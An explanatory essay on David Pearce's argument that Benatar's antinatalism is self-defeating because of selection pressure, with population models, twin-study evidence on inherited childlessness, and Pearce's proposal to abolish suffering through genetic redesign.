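# David Pearce on antinatalism and why he thinks it is self-defeating

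## Benatar's antinatalism and Pearce's plan to abolish suffering, 1995 to 2006

Antinatalism is the view that bringing new people, or new sentient beings, into existence is wrong or always a harm. David Benatar, a philosopher at the University of Cape Town, is probably its most influential living defender. David Pearce, a British philosopher born in 1959, shares much of the antinatalists' view of life as it is and calls himself a "soft" antinatalist. But he wants to end suffering by redesigning the biology of living things, including humans. He thinks childlessness cannot end it, because people who refuse to have children do not pass on whatever inclined them to refuse. He made that argument in a 2007 essay on Benatar's 2006 book, *Better Never To Have Been*. Both men had worked out their positions by then, and their reasons overlap more than their conclusions suggest.

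### Pearce's manifesto

In his online manifesto *The Hedonistic Imperative*, Pearce (1995) predicted that genetic engineering and nanotechnology would eliminate unpleasant experience in humans and other animals over the next thousand years or so. He calls this programme the abolitionist project.

Pearce argues that pain, anxiety and low mood evolved because they helped animals pass on their genes. He also argues that happiness is scarce for a related reason: after good or bad events, feedback mechanisms in the brain pull a person's mood back towards an average level, known as the hedonic set-point. His examples include lottery winners and newlyweds. If he is right, no political or economic reform can make people lastingly happy, because reform changes events but not the set-point.

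So Pearce proposes to raise the set-point itself, and raise it far. In the current abstract on BLTC Research's *The Hedonistic Imperative* page, he gives the aim as a world in which no experience falls below hedonic zero, the neutral point between unpleasant and pleasant experience. He argues that creatures who cannot feel bad could still avoid harm, because behaviour needs differences between states of mind, and those differences can all be between pleasant states. A person might pull a hand away from a flame because touching it makes them slightly less happy. He calls such a range of states gradients of bliss.

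Pearce's evidence in 1995 was thin. He pointed to "hyperthymic" people, whose baseline mood is high without being manic, and to tuberculosis patients in the early 1950s who became unexpectedly happy on the drug iproniazid, apparently without developing a tolerance to the effect. Both cases suggest that human mood can sit higher than it usually does, but neither comes close to showing that a mind could work without any experience worse than neutral.

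The programme rests on negative utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that most reduces suffering, with no duty to create happiness. Pearce (2009) remarked in *The Abolitionist Project* that with a different background he would probably just call himself a scientifically minded Buddhist. Because negative utilitarianism counts only suffering, it notoriously implies that an empty world has nothing wrong with it and that anyone who could painlessly empty this one should do so. Pearce accepted in 1995 that the view would oblige us to end the world if that were the only way to eliminate the suffering in it.

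BLTC Research's *The Pinprick Argument*, a 2005 essay that Pearce signed with his initials, argues that planned extinction is not a real option. Nobody could plan and carry out the end of all sentient life without causing distress, and most people will never agree to it. A negative utilitarian should therefore argue against the policy, because it is certain to fail and attempting it would add to suffering. According to the essay, the same person may still privately believe that it would have been better had the world never existed. Pearce had thus separated this belief from any policy of ending life a year before Benatar's book appeared.

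### Benatar's asymmetry

In *Better Never to Have Been*, Benatar (2006) argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm and that no life is worth starting. He applies this to every sentient being, though he writes mostly about humans. It does not follow that people should kill themselves, because someone who already exists has an interest in staying alive, and her life may well be worth continuing.

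Benatar's main argument compares a situation in which a person exists with one in which that person never does. Suppose a couple are wondering whether to have a daughter.

If they have her, she will feel pain at some point, and that is bad. She will also feel pleasure, and that is good. Benatar grants this without reservation, which already sets him apart from a negative utilitarian of Pearce's sort, who attaches no moral value to pleasure. (In an online symposium at the APJ, the Association for the Philosophy of Judaism, Benatar described his argument as "theory neutral".)

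If a couple does not have a child, the pain she would have felt never occurs. Benatar holds that this is good, even though nobody exists to enjoy the relief. Her pleasures never occur either, but he says a missing pleasure is bad only when somebody is deprived of it. An existing child who never gets to play is worse off for it. Nobody is deprived when a child never exists, so the absence of her pleasures is not bad.

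| | If she exists | If she never exists |
|---|---|---|
| Pain | Present: bad | Absent: good |
| Pleasure | Present: good | Absent: not bad |

Comparing the rows, Benatar argues that never existing is better than existing with respect to pain. He denies that existing is better with respect to pleasure, though one would expect it to be. In *Every Conceivable Harm*, a 2012 reply to his critics, he explains that "not bad" here means "not worse". If someone never exists, the absence of her pleasures is *not worse* than their presence would have been, because nobody misses them. He concludes that never existing has an advantage over existing, while existing has no advantage over never existing, so bringing someone into existence harms her.

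The amounts of pleasure and pain make no difference to this result. The philosopher David Boonin presented Benatar with the case of a Lucky Child who will have a million units of pleasure and only a hundred of pain. Benatar answers that the child is lucky compared with other children but still not lucky enough. On his view, even a life of delight with a single pinprick would be a harm, though a very small one.

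Benatar defends the asymmetry by arguing that it best explains four judgements he thinks most people already make. The first is that we have a duty not to create people who would be miserable, but no duty to create people who would be happy. The second is that it is odd to have a child for that child's own benefit, but not odd to refrain because the child would suffer. The third is that parents can regret, for a suffering child's sake, that they had the child, but nobody can regret, for a happy child's sake, that the child never existed. The fourth is that we are rightly sad about people suffering on a distant island, but do not grieve that an uninhabited island lacks happy inhabitants.

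Critics have mostly attacked the argument at this point, by offering other explanations of the same judgements. Thaddeus Metz, for instance, proposes that absent pain is merely "not bad" and absent pleasure merely "not good". That restores the symmetry between them, so enough pleasure could make a life worth starting. He explains the one-sided duty by the principle that people may start a life if and only if it would be worth continuing. Benatar replies that this principle restates the judgement about duties without explaining it, and that Metz has no explanation for the judgement about the uninhabited island. Symmetrical values also make one-sided regret hard to explain, because if a happy child's pleasures would have been good and their absence is not good, we seem to have reason to regret their absence.

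The reply seems fair against Metz, but it persuades only readers who make all four judgements. Somebody who feels a slight loss at the thought of the empty island has little reason to accept the asymmetry. Since the asymmetry more or less contains the conclusion, the argument depends heavily on a few intuitions.

### Why Benatar thinks people overrate their lives

The asymmetry would make every birth a harm, but it does not show how large the harm is. Benatar has a separate argument for that, which would count against having children even if the asymmetry failed. He thinks people are poor judges of how good their lives are, even though most say they are glad to be alive. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anti-Natalism* lists the psychological findings he relies on. People recall good experiences more readily than bad ones and expect the future to go better than it does, a tendency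 psychologists call the Pollyanna principle. They adapt to misfortune, so the well-being they report falls at first and then gradually rises again. They also rate their lives by comparison with other people's, which leaves out whatever is bad in everyone's life.

An upward bias means that people rate their lives too highly, but the true ratings could still be positive. To argue that they are negative, Benatar looks at what lives contain. Benatar (2015), in *‘We Are Creatures That Should Not Exist’*, cites the odds of cancer in Britain, where 40 per cent of men and 37 per cent of women develop it at some point, and calls it reckless to impose such odds on somebody new. In an interview, Farsight's *The Case for Anti-Natalism*, he observed that there is chronic pain but no chronic pleasure. He added that most people would refuse an hour of the worst possible pain even in exchange for 23 hours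 of the most sublime pleasure. These points are strong evidence against the idea that pain and pleasure cancel out unit for unit. It is much less clear that they show ordinary lives are bad overall, and the philosopher David DeGrazia has objected that the gladness of so many people is itself some evidence that their lives go well.

The finding about adaptation also matters for Pearce, who calls it the hedonic treadmill. In the interview, Benatar describes a person who loses the use of her legs in an accident, rates her life much lower, and some time later rates it nearly as high as before. For Pearce, this recovery reflects a hedonic set-point and is a reason to think that only biology can make people lastingly happier, whereas Benatar takes it as a reason to distrust the later rating. These readings are in some tension, because if her mood has recovered, the later rating accurately reports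 how she feels, and Benatar needs a standard other than mood to call it wrong.

Benatar thinks there are standards for judging the quality of a life that don't depend on what the person living it believes. He asked Farsight to imagine that somebody genetically engineers slaves who suffer great hardship but are happy to be slaves. He argued that breeding them would still be unacceptable. This is a good argument against taking people's word for the quality of their lives, but it has less force against Pearce, because the descendants he imagines would have no suffering to accept.

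### Extinction by having no children

Benatar recommends that people stop having children. If everybody did, humanity would die out within a lifetime or so, and he thinks that would be an improvement. He rejects murder and any duty of suicide, because killing people violates their rights and ceasing to exist harms people in ways that never existing does not. He also rejects coercive policies and prefers a slow phasing out. He concedes that the last generation would probably suffer considerably for lack of successors, but creating more people to spare the existing ones that fate strikes him as a kind of Ponzi scheme.

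In the preface to the book, Benatar wrote that he did not expect it to have "any impact on baby-making" and that procreation would "continue undeterred". He published it because he thought the view needed stating whether or not anybody accepted it. In the introduction, he gave an evolutionary reason for resistance to his view: "Those with pro-natal views are more likely to pass on their genes." He added that in a democracy, people committed to having no children could never, in the long run, outvote people committed to having them.

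Benatar was therefore already aware of the fact Pearce would use against him a year later. He treats it as an explanation of why people reject his conclusion, not as an objection to it, partly because his advice can do some good even if not everyone follows it. He calculates that if every couple had three children, one original pair would have 88,572 descendants over ten generations. On his view, a couple who decline to start that line prevent a great deal of harm, even if other couples keep having children.

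Benatar's recommendation also would not end all suffering, because wild animals would continue to reproduce. His argument covers all sentient beings, but he notes that people can act on it only by not having children and by not breeding animals.

Benatar and Pearce agree on much else. Both hold that suffering matters in a way that missing happiness does not, in animals as well as people. Both think that natural selection has left us with a rosier view of life than the facts support, and neither thinks a lifeless planet is bad in itself. They disagree about how to end suffering in practice. Benatar holds that the only guaranteed way to keep a possible person from suffering is never to create that person. Pearce thinks that people will keep having children regardless, and that we should change what those children are capable of feeling.

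Benatar has a reply to the hope that technology will end suffering. When Farsight's interviewer asked about a future implant that would switch off pain, he compared it to anaesthesia, which dates only from the 19th century. He asked whether an ancient optimist who foresaw anaesthesia could have used that prospect to justify generations of children having their teeth pulled and limbs cut off while fully conscious. The question is hard for anyone who wants to have children now because a cure will come later. Pearce, though, could answer no and still doubt that persuading some ancient people not to have children would have brought the end of suffering any nearer.

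## Pearce's 2007 argument that selection defeats antinatalism

Pearce's answer to Benatar is a short essay, "Selection Pressure and Radical Anti-Natalism", which he wrote in 2007 and revised in 2017. By "radical" antinatalism he means universal childlessness offered as the solution to suffering; he later called this "hard" antinatalism. Selection pressure is the tendency of inherited traits that lower the number of surviving offspring to become rarer over generations. Pearce's essay on Benatar makes the argument in a few sentences and leaves some steps implicit. Spelled out, it runs roughly like this:

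1. People differ in how strongly they are disposed to forgo having children.
2. They inherit part of this difference from their parents.
3. People who act on the disposition leave fewer descendants than people who don't.
4. So the disposition becomes rarer with each generation.
5. So people go on having children, and antinatalism never brings suffering to an end.

The weak point is the move from step 4 to step 5. Step 4 is about proportions, and a trait can become rarer in a population that is dying out. For births to continue, some people must be so resistant to antinatalism that their families more than replace themselves, and they must pass that resistance on.

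Pearce was still making this argument in 2021, when he answered questions on The Philosophy Forum, a discussion site. In the thread, *Transhumanism with Guest Speaker David Pearce*, he wrote that selection pressure dooms Benatar's plea "to fall on deaf ears". He also called the argument "fatal" to hard antinatalism and complained that Benatar and others "simply don't get to grips" with it. That seems a little unfair, since Benatar had made the evolutionary point himself. Pearce was more generous in the 2007 essay, where he called Benatar "realistic about his prospects of success".

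### What "self-defeating" could mean

Pearce calls radical antinatalist ethics "self-defeating". He means that the policy cannot reach its goal, because he says it "will fail" as a recipe for human extinction. He also means that its supporters die out, since "there will always be selection pressure against its practitioners". Antinatalists want to leave no descendants, so this counts against them only because other people's descendants remain.

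The word could also mean that the policy makes matters worse. Suppose people who refuse to have children out of compassion are more compassionate than average, and compassion is partly inherited. Their refusal would then leave later generations slightly less compassionate. This would be the most damaging charge to an antinatalist, because it would make every refusal a possible cause of later suffering. Pearce's essay doesn't make this charge, which would require evidence that antinatalists are unusually compassionate and that their absence would noticeably change how later people behave. He does argue that humans must survive because no other species can systematically prevent harm to the rest of the living world, but that is a reason to fear antinatalism's success and has nothing to do with selection.

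The selection argument does not refute the claim that being born is a harm, because a belief can be true even if everyone who acts on it dies childless. Pearce accepts this. He separates Benatar's "diagnosis" from his "policy prescription" and attacks only the prescription. In 2021 he said that he accepts a version of Benatar's asymmetry.

Even if the argument succeeds, staying childless can still prevent harm. Pearce calls the personal decision "morally admirable" and denies only that it is a "global solution". As Benatar had argued, a couple who decline to have a child prevent harm whatever other couples do. Selection doesn't replace the missing child, because it increases other families' share of the next generation without making them have more children. So an antinatalist could accept all five steps of the argument and still refuse to have children.

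### A worked example

The argument depends on inherited differences in people's tendency to renounce having children, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in each generation a fraction *c* of people renounce having children, and the rest average 2.2 children per couple. Ignoring early deaths, each generation is then (1 − *c*) × 1.1 times the size of the one before. If *c* is the same in every family, the population shrinks for as long as *c* stays above about 9 per cent. Selection cannot reverse the decline, because it has no inherited differences to act on.

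Now suppose that, at the start, 95 per cent of people come from receptive families, where 30 per cent of each generation renounce children. The other 5 per cent come from resistant families, where only 2 per cent do. Children always inherit their family's type and marry someone of the same type. The receptive population then shrinks by 23 per cent a generation, while the resistant population grows by 7.8 per cent.

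| Generation | Receptive families | Resistant families | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0 | 5.0 | 100.0 |
| 5 | 25.7 | 7.3 | 33.0 |
| 12 | 4.1 | 12.3 | 16.4 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 22.5 | 23.0 |
| 30 | 0.0 | 47.6 | 47.6 |
| 40 | 0.0 | 100.9 | 100.9 |

The population falls to about 16 per cent of its original size by generation 12 or 13, but by then three quarters of the people alive come from resistant families. The population recovers fully by about generation 40, and after that almost no one accepts antinatalism.

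Pearce predicts this outcome, but it is slow. If a generation lasts 30 years, the recovery takes 1,200 years, and only about 41 per cent as many people are born in that time as in a population of constant size. After the thousand years or so that Pearce allowed for his own project, the population would still be around 60 per cent of its original size. If lives are as bad as Benatar thinks, the policy would have prevented an enormous amount of suffering even though it failed.

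The recovery also fails if too many children of resistant families take up the outlook of receptive ones. If more than about 7 per cent do so in each generation, and none move the other way, resistant families no longer replace themselves and the whole population dwindles towards zero. Pearce's conclusion therefore depends on whether resistance to antinatalism runs in families and how well families retain it.

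### Whether people inherit a disposition to stay childless

The best evidence on inheritance comes from twins. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half, so if identical twins are more alike in some trait than fraternal twins, genes probably contribute to it. Researchers use this comparison to estimate heritability, the share of a trait's variation within a population that is due to genetic differences.

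Verweij, Mills and colleagues (2017), in *Sexual dimorphism in the genetic influence on human childlessness*, studied 9,942 Swedish twins born between 1911 and 1958, who were all old enough to have finished having children. About 13 per cent were childless. Among men, the correlation for childlessness was 0.50 between identical twins and 0.17 between fraternal twins. Among women, it was 0.46 and 0.28. From these figures, the researchers estimated heritability at 47 per cent, with a margin of error from 37 to 58 per cent. They found no significant effect of the twins' shared home. The remaining 53 per cent came from differences between twins raised together, such as partners, friends and luck, and from measurement error.

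This supports step 2 less strongly than it first appears, because Verweij and colleagues could not distinguish people who chose to have no children from people who wanted them and never had them. Some of the inherited difference probably has little to do with choice. *Reduced reproductive success is associated with selective constraint on human genes* (*Nature*, 2022) found that damaging variants in certain genes markedly reduce reproductive success, mainly through childlessness and more in men than in women. Men who carry these variants may be childless without ever having considered antinatalism.

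The Swedish results also suggest that selection against childlessness may be slow. Opposite-sex twins showed no resemblance in childlessness, and in the best-fitting model different genes influenced it in men and women. If that is right, a variant that tends to keep men childless can still be passed on by their sisters, because it doesn't have the same effect in women.

Heritability estimates for the number of children are lower. Mills and Tropf (2015), in *The Biodemography of Fertility*, reviewed twin studies with estimates between 0.24 and 0.43 for women and between 0.24 and 0.28 for men, depending on the country and period. Researchers can also look for genetic effects without twins, by testing whether unrelated people who share more of the common genetic variants have more similar family sizes. Using this method on 4,865 British and Dutch women, Tropf, Stulp and colleagues (2015), in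 *Human Fertility, Molecular Genetics, and Natural Selection in Modern Societies*, attributed only 10 per cent of the variation to common variants, with a standard error of 5 percentage points.

Pearce needs evidence about the desire for children, since that is closest to the disposition in his argument. Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, cite an American study that estimated heritabilities between 0.24 and 0.76 for desired, ideal and expected family size. They also note that the heritability of fertility was close to zero before birth rates began their modern fall and reached 0.4 to 0.5 among Danish women during it. A natural explanation is that a weak desire for children made little difference to family size until people could act on it. If so, selection on the desire itself has only recently become strong.

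So people probably inherit part of their desire for children. These studies did not measure receptiveness to antinatalism, which is a moral view about other people's suffering. Someone who longs for children but refuses on principle to have them would pass on neither the genes behind the longing nor those behind the principle.

### Whether selection can reverse falling birth rates

Even if the desire for children is heritable, the effect might be too small to matter. Collins and Page tried to measure it by adding heritability to the United Nations' population model. They start from the fact that the average child comes from a larger family than the average woman has. If half of all women had four children and half had none, the average would be two, but every child would be one of four siblings. Children who inherit some of their parents' fertility therefore raise the average in the next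 generation.

In the model, fertility rises each generation by heritability multiplied by the gap between these two averages. Collins and Page set heritability at 0.3. They assume that family sizes follow a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for how counts vary around an average, so the gap is exactly one child. Modelled fertility therefore rises by 0.3 children per woman each generation in every country that has completed its transition to small families, however low it starts.

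Adding heritability to the model raised its median forecast for world fertility at the end of this century from 1.82 to 2.21 births per woman. Europe's figure rose from 1.83 to 2.46, and the forecast for world population in 2100 rose from 11.3 to 12.4 billion.

This looks like the recovery in the worked example, but the model assumes that nothing new lowers fertility. Collins and Page acknowledge this assumption and concede that such events are "not implausible", giving the example of virtual reality so attractive that it changes how much people see of each other. They also describe an earlier model by the demographer Martin Kolk and two colleagues, in which a new low-fertility lifestyle spreads quickly by imitation. People who still prefer large families then gradually take over, and fertility recovers. If new lifestyles keep arriving fast enough, however, fertility can stay low. Other demographers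 have objected to forecasts of this kind because children of large families often choose small ones, as in the example where 7 per cent switching was enough to prevent a recovery.

Recent birth rates show little sign yet of the rise that Collins and Page forecast. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* put world fertility at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. According to IntelliNews' *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, the researchers Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick estimate that in 2026 humanity is probably already below replacement, the level at which each generation just replaces the last, which they put at about 2.20 worldwide. The UN expects fertility to fall below replacement two decades later, though the estimates differ by only a few hundredths of a child. BioEdge (2026) reports a forecast of 1.8 in 2050 and 1.6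 in 2100. World fertility is already about as low as Collins and Page expected it to be in 2100, but this does not refute them, because they predicted a fall before the rise.

*How Long Will Population Fall?*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, contrasted forecasts based on heritability with research suggesting that fertility could fall far below replacement. One of the paper's two authors replied there that heritability acts against the decline, but granted that it was fair to ask whether fertility would ever rebound above replacement.

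This uncertainty matters less for Pearce's argument than for Collins and Page's. Theirs requires selection to raise fertility within decades, whereas his requires it only to prevent extinction. At a steady 1.6 births per woman, each generation is roughly three quarters the size of the last, and eight billion people would take about a thousand years to dwindle to one million. That gives a resistant minority plenty of time to grow. Low birth rates also do not show that many people would agree to have no children, since most people who have one or two are not antinatalists.

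### Ideas that spread by persuasion

An obvious objection is that antinatalism spreads by argument. Benatar's readers did not inherit the view from antinatalist parents, and an idea can survive even if its believers have no children, as long as people born to other parents keep adopting it.

In 2021 Pearce told the forum that antinatalists "can't hope to win", citing *God's little rabbits*, a Scientific American column by the psychologist Jesse Bering. The column summarises research by Michael Blume, a German scholar of religion. Worldwide, people who never attend religious services average 1.67 children, and those who attend more than once a week average 2.5. In the Swiss census of 2000, which covered almost 96 per cent of the population, women with no religion averaged 1.11 births, Jewish women 2.06 and Hindu women 2.79.

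The column also compares two Christian groups, the Shakers and the Amish. The Shakers discouraged or forbade reproduction and relied on converts, and they dwindled as their members aged. Amish women have six to eight children on average, and about 80 per cent of those children choose to stay in the community. In 2008 there were 231,000 Amish, and their numbers were doubling about every 20 years. The Shakers are probably the closest historical test of a childless movement, and their decline supports Pearce's argument.

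Other evidence on religion favours the objection, because it shows persuasion having a much larger effect than reproduction. The Durango Herald reported figures from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, in which atheists averaged 1.6 children and agnostics 1.3. The number of Americans without a religion was still growing, because people kept leaving the faiths they grew up in. Some 18 per cent of adults had been raised in a religion and had left it, while 4 per cent had moved the other way.

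Upbringing can work against selection too. *Only Children and Low Family Size Ideals* compared Chinese people born just before and just after the one-child policy began in 1980. Being more likely to grow up without siblings made people want fewer children. Growing up in a small family can thus lead people to prefer small families without any genetic change. In the same 2021 thread, Pearce dismissed worries about overpopulation by noting that "Fertility rates are plunging worldwide", a decline too fast for genetic change to explain.

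A self-described evolutionary psychologist gave a good reply to the objection on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in doing good effectively. The psychologist was responding to *Imposing a Lifestyle*, in which the antinatalists Häyry and Sukenick (2023) offered a new case for having no children, and argued that all such arguments are futile on an evolutionary timescale. For antinatalism to bring about extinction, it would have to spread so fast that every human lineage ended "at roughly the same time, within a few generations". If even a few lineages held out, all future people would descend from them and would have stronger defences against the idea.

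The comment is right about what extinction requires. Antinatalism has to convert practically everyone, including the people least inclined to listen, whereas a religion can thrive by converting a fifth of the population. But the comment overstates the need for speed. Lineages could end centuries apart, as long as the holdouts kept losing children to antinatalism faster than they could replace them. With modest birth rates, as in the worked example, small losses would be enough. At six children per woman, more than two thirds of the children would have to leave and stay childless in every generation, whereas the Amish lose about a fifth of theirs.

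## Genetic redesign as the alternative to extinction, from 2007 to the present

In the second half of his 2007 essay, Pearce supposes that some version of Benatar's diagnosis is right and asks what people should do about it. He answers that they should keep having children and change the genes those children inherit. He thinks selection could help this plan, because parents would take over part of the selecting.

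Parents choosing among embryos could reject a genetic variant because it would make their child miserable, even if natural selection had favoured it. In 2021, Pearce told The Philosophy Forum that he expects selection pressure against such variants to be at least as severe as the pressure against those that cause cystic fibrosis.

Parents would not need to share his ethics. In BLTC Research's 2005 essay, he predicted that most would simply want happy, clever and affectionate children. Those children would want the same for their own, starting from a higher baseline, so the hedonic set-point would keep rising across generations. BLTC Research's *The Reproductive Revolution* (2008), the text of a talk he gave in Zagreb, predicted that in a thousand years people's worst moments would be better than today's best ones.

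Pearce illustrates the change with a rough scale on which human experience now runs from −10 to +10, with most people's set-points a little above or below zero. A later civilisation might run from +70 to +100, though he says this "isn't a prediction". He made this range wider than today's, 30 points instead of 20, to answer critics who think a world without suffering would have less variety of feeling. His nearer goal is a society in which everyone is as cheerful as the most cheerful people alive now, with a range of perhaps 0 to +10.

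Pearce expects the technology to spread in stages. Embryo screening, testing embryos made by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) before choosing one to implant, is the least controversial. Gene editing would follow, first against diseases caused by a single gene, then against abnormal sensitivity to pain, low mood and other mental illness. He calls this prospect "disappointingly slow".

The plan depends on parents giving high priority to happiness. Hardly anyone would choose depression for a child. But parents also want their children to succeed, and those who think worry drives achievement might not remove all of it.

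### Genes for pain and mood

Pearce's main examples are three stretches of DNA. *SCN9A* helps nerves carry pain signals. People with no working copy feel no pain, and some variants make people unusually sensitive to it. *FAAH* carries the instructions for an enzyme that breaks down anandamide, a substance the body makes that affects pain and mood and resembles the active ingredient of cannabis. The neighbouring *FAAH-OUT* helps keep *FAAH* active. Pearce would like to offer all prospective parents screening or editing so that their children could have "benign" versions of all three.

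His best human example is Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman who came to researchers' attention after needing almost no pain relief following hand surgery in her sixties. She lacks part of *FAAH-OUT* and carries a variant that weakens *FAAH*. Pearce describes her as someone who never feels depressed, anxious or in pain, and says the challenge is to create a civilisation of such people.

Cameron's case is much better evidence than Pearce had in 1995, because it links an unusually happy temperament to a plausible genetic cause. But she is one person, and the same genetic changes might affect other people differently. She also has memory lapses, and has often burned herself without noticing until she smelled her skin burning.

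### Why Pearce wants gradients and not constant bliss

Unvarying bliss would also end suffering, but Pearce thinks it would fail for the same reason as antinatalism. He observes that "wireheads don't want to raise baby wireheads". A wirehead, someone who gets pleasure from direct stimulation of the brain, has no reason to do anything else, including raising children, so a population of wireheads would die out.

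People living on gradients of bliss could still want children, miss them when they were away and hurry to help them without dropping below hedonic zero. Pearce points out that the most cheerful people today tend to have more desires than average, while depressed people are often unmotivated. He therefore sees no reason for selection to work against a high set-point as such.

This is plausible for mood. Physical pain is harder to replace, and the best evidence on this comes from Trisel (2012), a critic of Benatar. *How Best to Prevent Future Persons From Suffering* argues that people are better off with the capacity for pain. Those born without it bite their tongues, burn themselves and often die in childhood. The physician Paul Brand tried to protect patients who could not feel pain by giving them sensors that set off a piercing sound or blinking lights. The patients ignored the warnings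 or switched them off.

Trisel also imagines a warning that feels pleasant, and objects that people would hold on to a hot object to enjoy it. This objection doesn't apply to Pearce's proposal, in which touching the object makes a person less happy. Brand's experience is more troubling, because it suggests that people can disregard a warning if it isn't unpleasant. Pearce's counterexample is playing chess against his computer. He always wants to win and always loses, but losing never makes him suffer. However, losing at chess does him no harm, whereas a burn has to interrupt whatever else a person is enjoying. Whether a fall from +90 to +70 could do that is an open empirical question. Pearce concedes that a mind built entirely on gradients of bliss would be "a leap into the unknown" for civilisation and would need exhaustive research first.

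### What screening and editing can do now

By 2025, American companies were selling prospective parents genetic scores for their IVF embryos. These scores add up the small effects of many variants and cover disease risks and, at some companies, traits such as intelligence. Scores for depression or well-being are weak, accounting for at most a few per cent of the differences between people, and usually less in people without European ancestry.

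Such a score could shift a child's mood only a little, as a short calculation shows. The gain from picking the top-scoring embryo, in standard deviations of the trait, is roughly *k* × *R* / √2, where *k* is how far the best of several random draws usually lies above the average (1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten) and *R*² is the share of the variation that the score predicts. Dividing by √2 accounts for siblings differing less than strangers.

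| Share of variation predicted | Best of 5 embryos | Best of 10 embryos |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| 5 per cent | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 35 per cent | 0.49 | 0.64 |

The last row describes a perfect score, since twin studies put the heritability of well-being at roughly 35 per cent. If one standard deviation is two points on Pearce's scale, a couple choosing among five embryos with a score that predicts 5 per cent of the variation would gain less than half a point for their child. With a perfect score, the gain would be about one point. Even at one point per generation, set-points would take some 70 generations to reach +70. Parents would run out of useful variants long before then, because screening can only choose among the variants they already carry.

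So screening could make severe depression somewhat rarer, but it could not produce the world Pearce describes. He seems to accept this, since he calls editing the germline, the DNA people pass on to their children, the only long-term solution. But editing is difficult too, because ordinary differences in mood come from thousands of variants with tiny effects, and genetic changes as powerful as Cameron's are rare.

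Heritable editing is also illegal in most countries that have rules about it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos he had edited, and a Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to try heritable editing. In 2025 three organisations representing researchers and companies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium, while several American start-ups announced plans to develop the technology.

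American surveys have found that most people approve of screening embryos for disease, including psychiatric illness, and that far fewer approve of choosing traits. This fits the order in which Pearce expects the technology to spread, but it doesn't show that parents would go on to remove ordinary sadness, or that people who could conceive without IVF would use it for that purpose. Benatar wrote, in a line that Trisel quotes, that having children is "usually the consequence of sex rather than the result of a decision". Many parents may therefore never choose an embryo.

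### Whether people who refuse could outbreed people who accept

Pearce's argument against antinatalism could also undermine his own proposal. Parental choice removes harmful variants only in families that use the technology. Natural selection still operates between families, and if families that refuse it have more children, their share of the population will grow.

Suppose that 90 per cent of people use the technology and average 1.6 children per couple, while the other 10 per cent refuse it and average 2.4. If children always make the same choice as their parents, refusers become a majority within six generations. If a fifth of the refusers' children adopt the technology in each generation, about the rate at which Amish children leave their community, refusers settle at two fifths of the population. They eventually disappear only if a third or more of their children adopt it.

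Pearce himself supplied much of the case for this worry. To show that antinatalists cannot win, he cited evidence that religious people have more children than secular people. In the same discussion, he predicted that "religious and bioconservative prejudice" would delay his reproductive revolution. He therefore expects resistance largely from people whose numbers he also expects to grow. He also conceded that suffering will continue indefinitely if parents go on having children "naturally".

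His proposal still has an advantage over antinatalism, because people who accept it can have children. A high set-point doesn't require a small family, and people who love life might want large ones. Antinatalists can't avoid the problem this way, because they recommend having no children.

Pearce also expects the technology to be popular. He asks how many people would turn down the chance to be much cleverer, happier and indefinitely youthful. But to end suffering completely, nearly everyone would have to accept the technology, and he calls the political change needed for that "fathomlessly complicated".

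A legal ban could stop parents from having children without genetic redesign. Pearce has asked whether tradition-minded parents should be allowed to have "pain-ridden children" once the alternative exists, and he predicts that doing so may come to look like "outright child abuse". He distinguishes this prediction from a call for a ban, and says that nobody will force people to be happy. A ban would also weaken his comparison with antinatalism. If governments may compel people to accept genetic redesign, an antinatalist could reply that they could also compel people to stop having children. And parents who refused redesign could outbreed everyone else and eventually vote the ban down, as Benatar noted of people committed to having children.

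### Other animals

Even if every human parent took part, most suffering might remain, because wild animals would go on starving and eating one another. In his essay, Pearce proposes long-acting contraception, redesigned ecosystems and gene drives. Without contraception, animals no longer killed by predators would multiply until they starved.

A gene drive is a piece of DNA that copies itself from one chromosome to its partner, so that nearly all of an animal's offspring inherit it, rather than the usual half. This could overcome the objection that animals that feel less pain would have fewer young. In the simplest case, a drive that all offspring inherit can spread as long as its carriers have more than half as many young as other animals.

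The advantage may not last, because selection also favours variants that block the drive. Most tests so far have used caged insects, which is a long way from rewriting the emotions of vertebrates. Pearce suggests starting with small, self-contained ecosystems. Because cat lovers would be so upset by the extinction of the cat family, he would also keep it, but genetically alter its members so that they no longer kill.

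### Why a negative utilitarian would not choose extinction

These animals give Pearce one of his reasons for wanting humans to survive, since no other species could systematically help them.

Whether this case for human survival should persuade a negative utilitarian depends partly on how people use their power. They might abolish suffering in the wild, or they might keep farming animals in terrible conditions and eventually spread suffering to other planets. Pearce calls our treatment of animals today frightful and expects cultured meat to end it.

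Pearce still thinks, as he did in the 2005 essay, that people will never agree to die out. He estimated then that at most a few thousand people called themselves negative utilitarians, and he was already arguing that "life-lovers" would out-reproduce them.

Pearce also wants the law to uphold the sanctity of life and to forbid doctors from killing patients in chronic pain without their consent. He calls the sanctity of life a "fiction" but thinks abandoning it would have worse consequences. That seems right, if incomplete, because patients who feared their doctors would suffer from the fear, and some would avoid treatment that could have helped them.

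### The Pinprick Argument

These reasons are all practical, but the classic objection to negative utilitarianism is about principle. Knutsson (2019) traces it to the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius, who raised it against his own view in 1955, and to R. N. Smart, who published an English version in 1958. As the philosopher Toby Ord explains the objection in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, a consistent negative utilitarian would support destroying the world, even by violent means, because this would cause little suffering compared with everyday life.

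The Pinprick Argument concerns a world without the horrors that make this conclusion tempting. Everyone in it is happy, and the only unpleasant experience that will ever occur is a single pinprick. Strict negative utilitarianism still implies that it would be better if that world had never existed, and that someone who could end it painlessly before the pinprick should do so.

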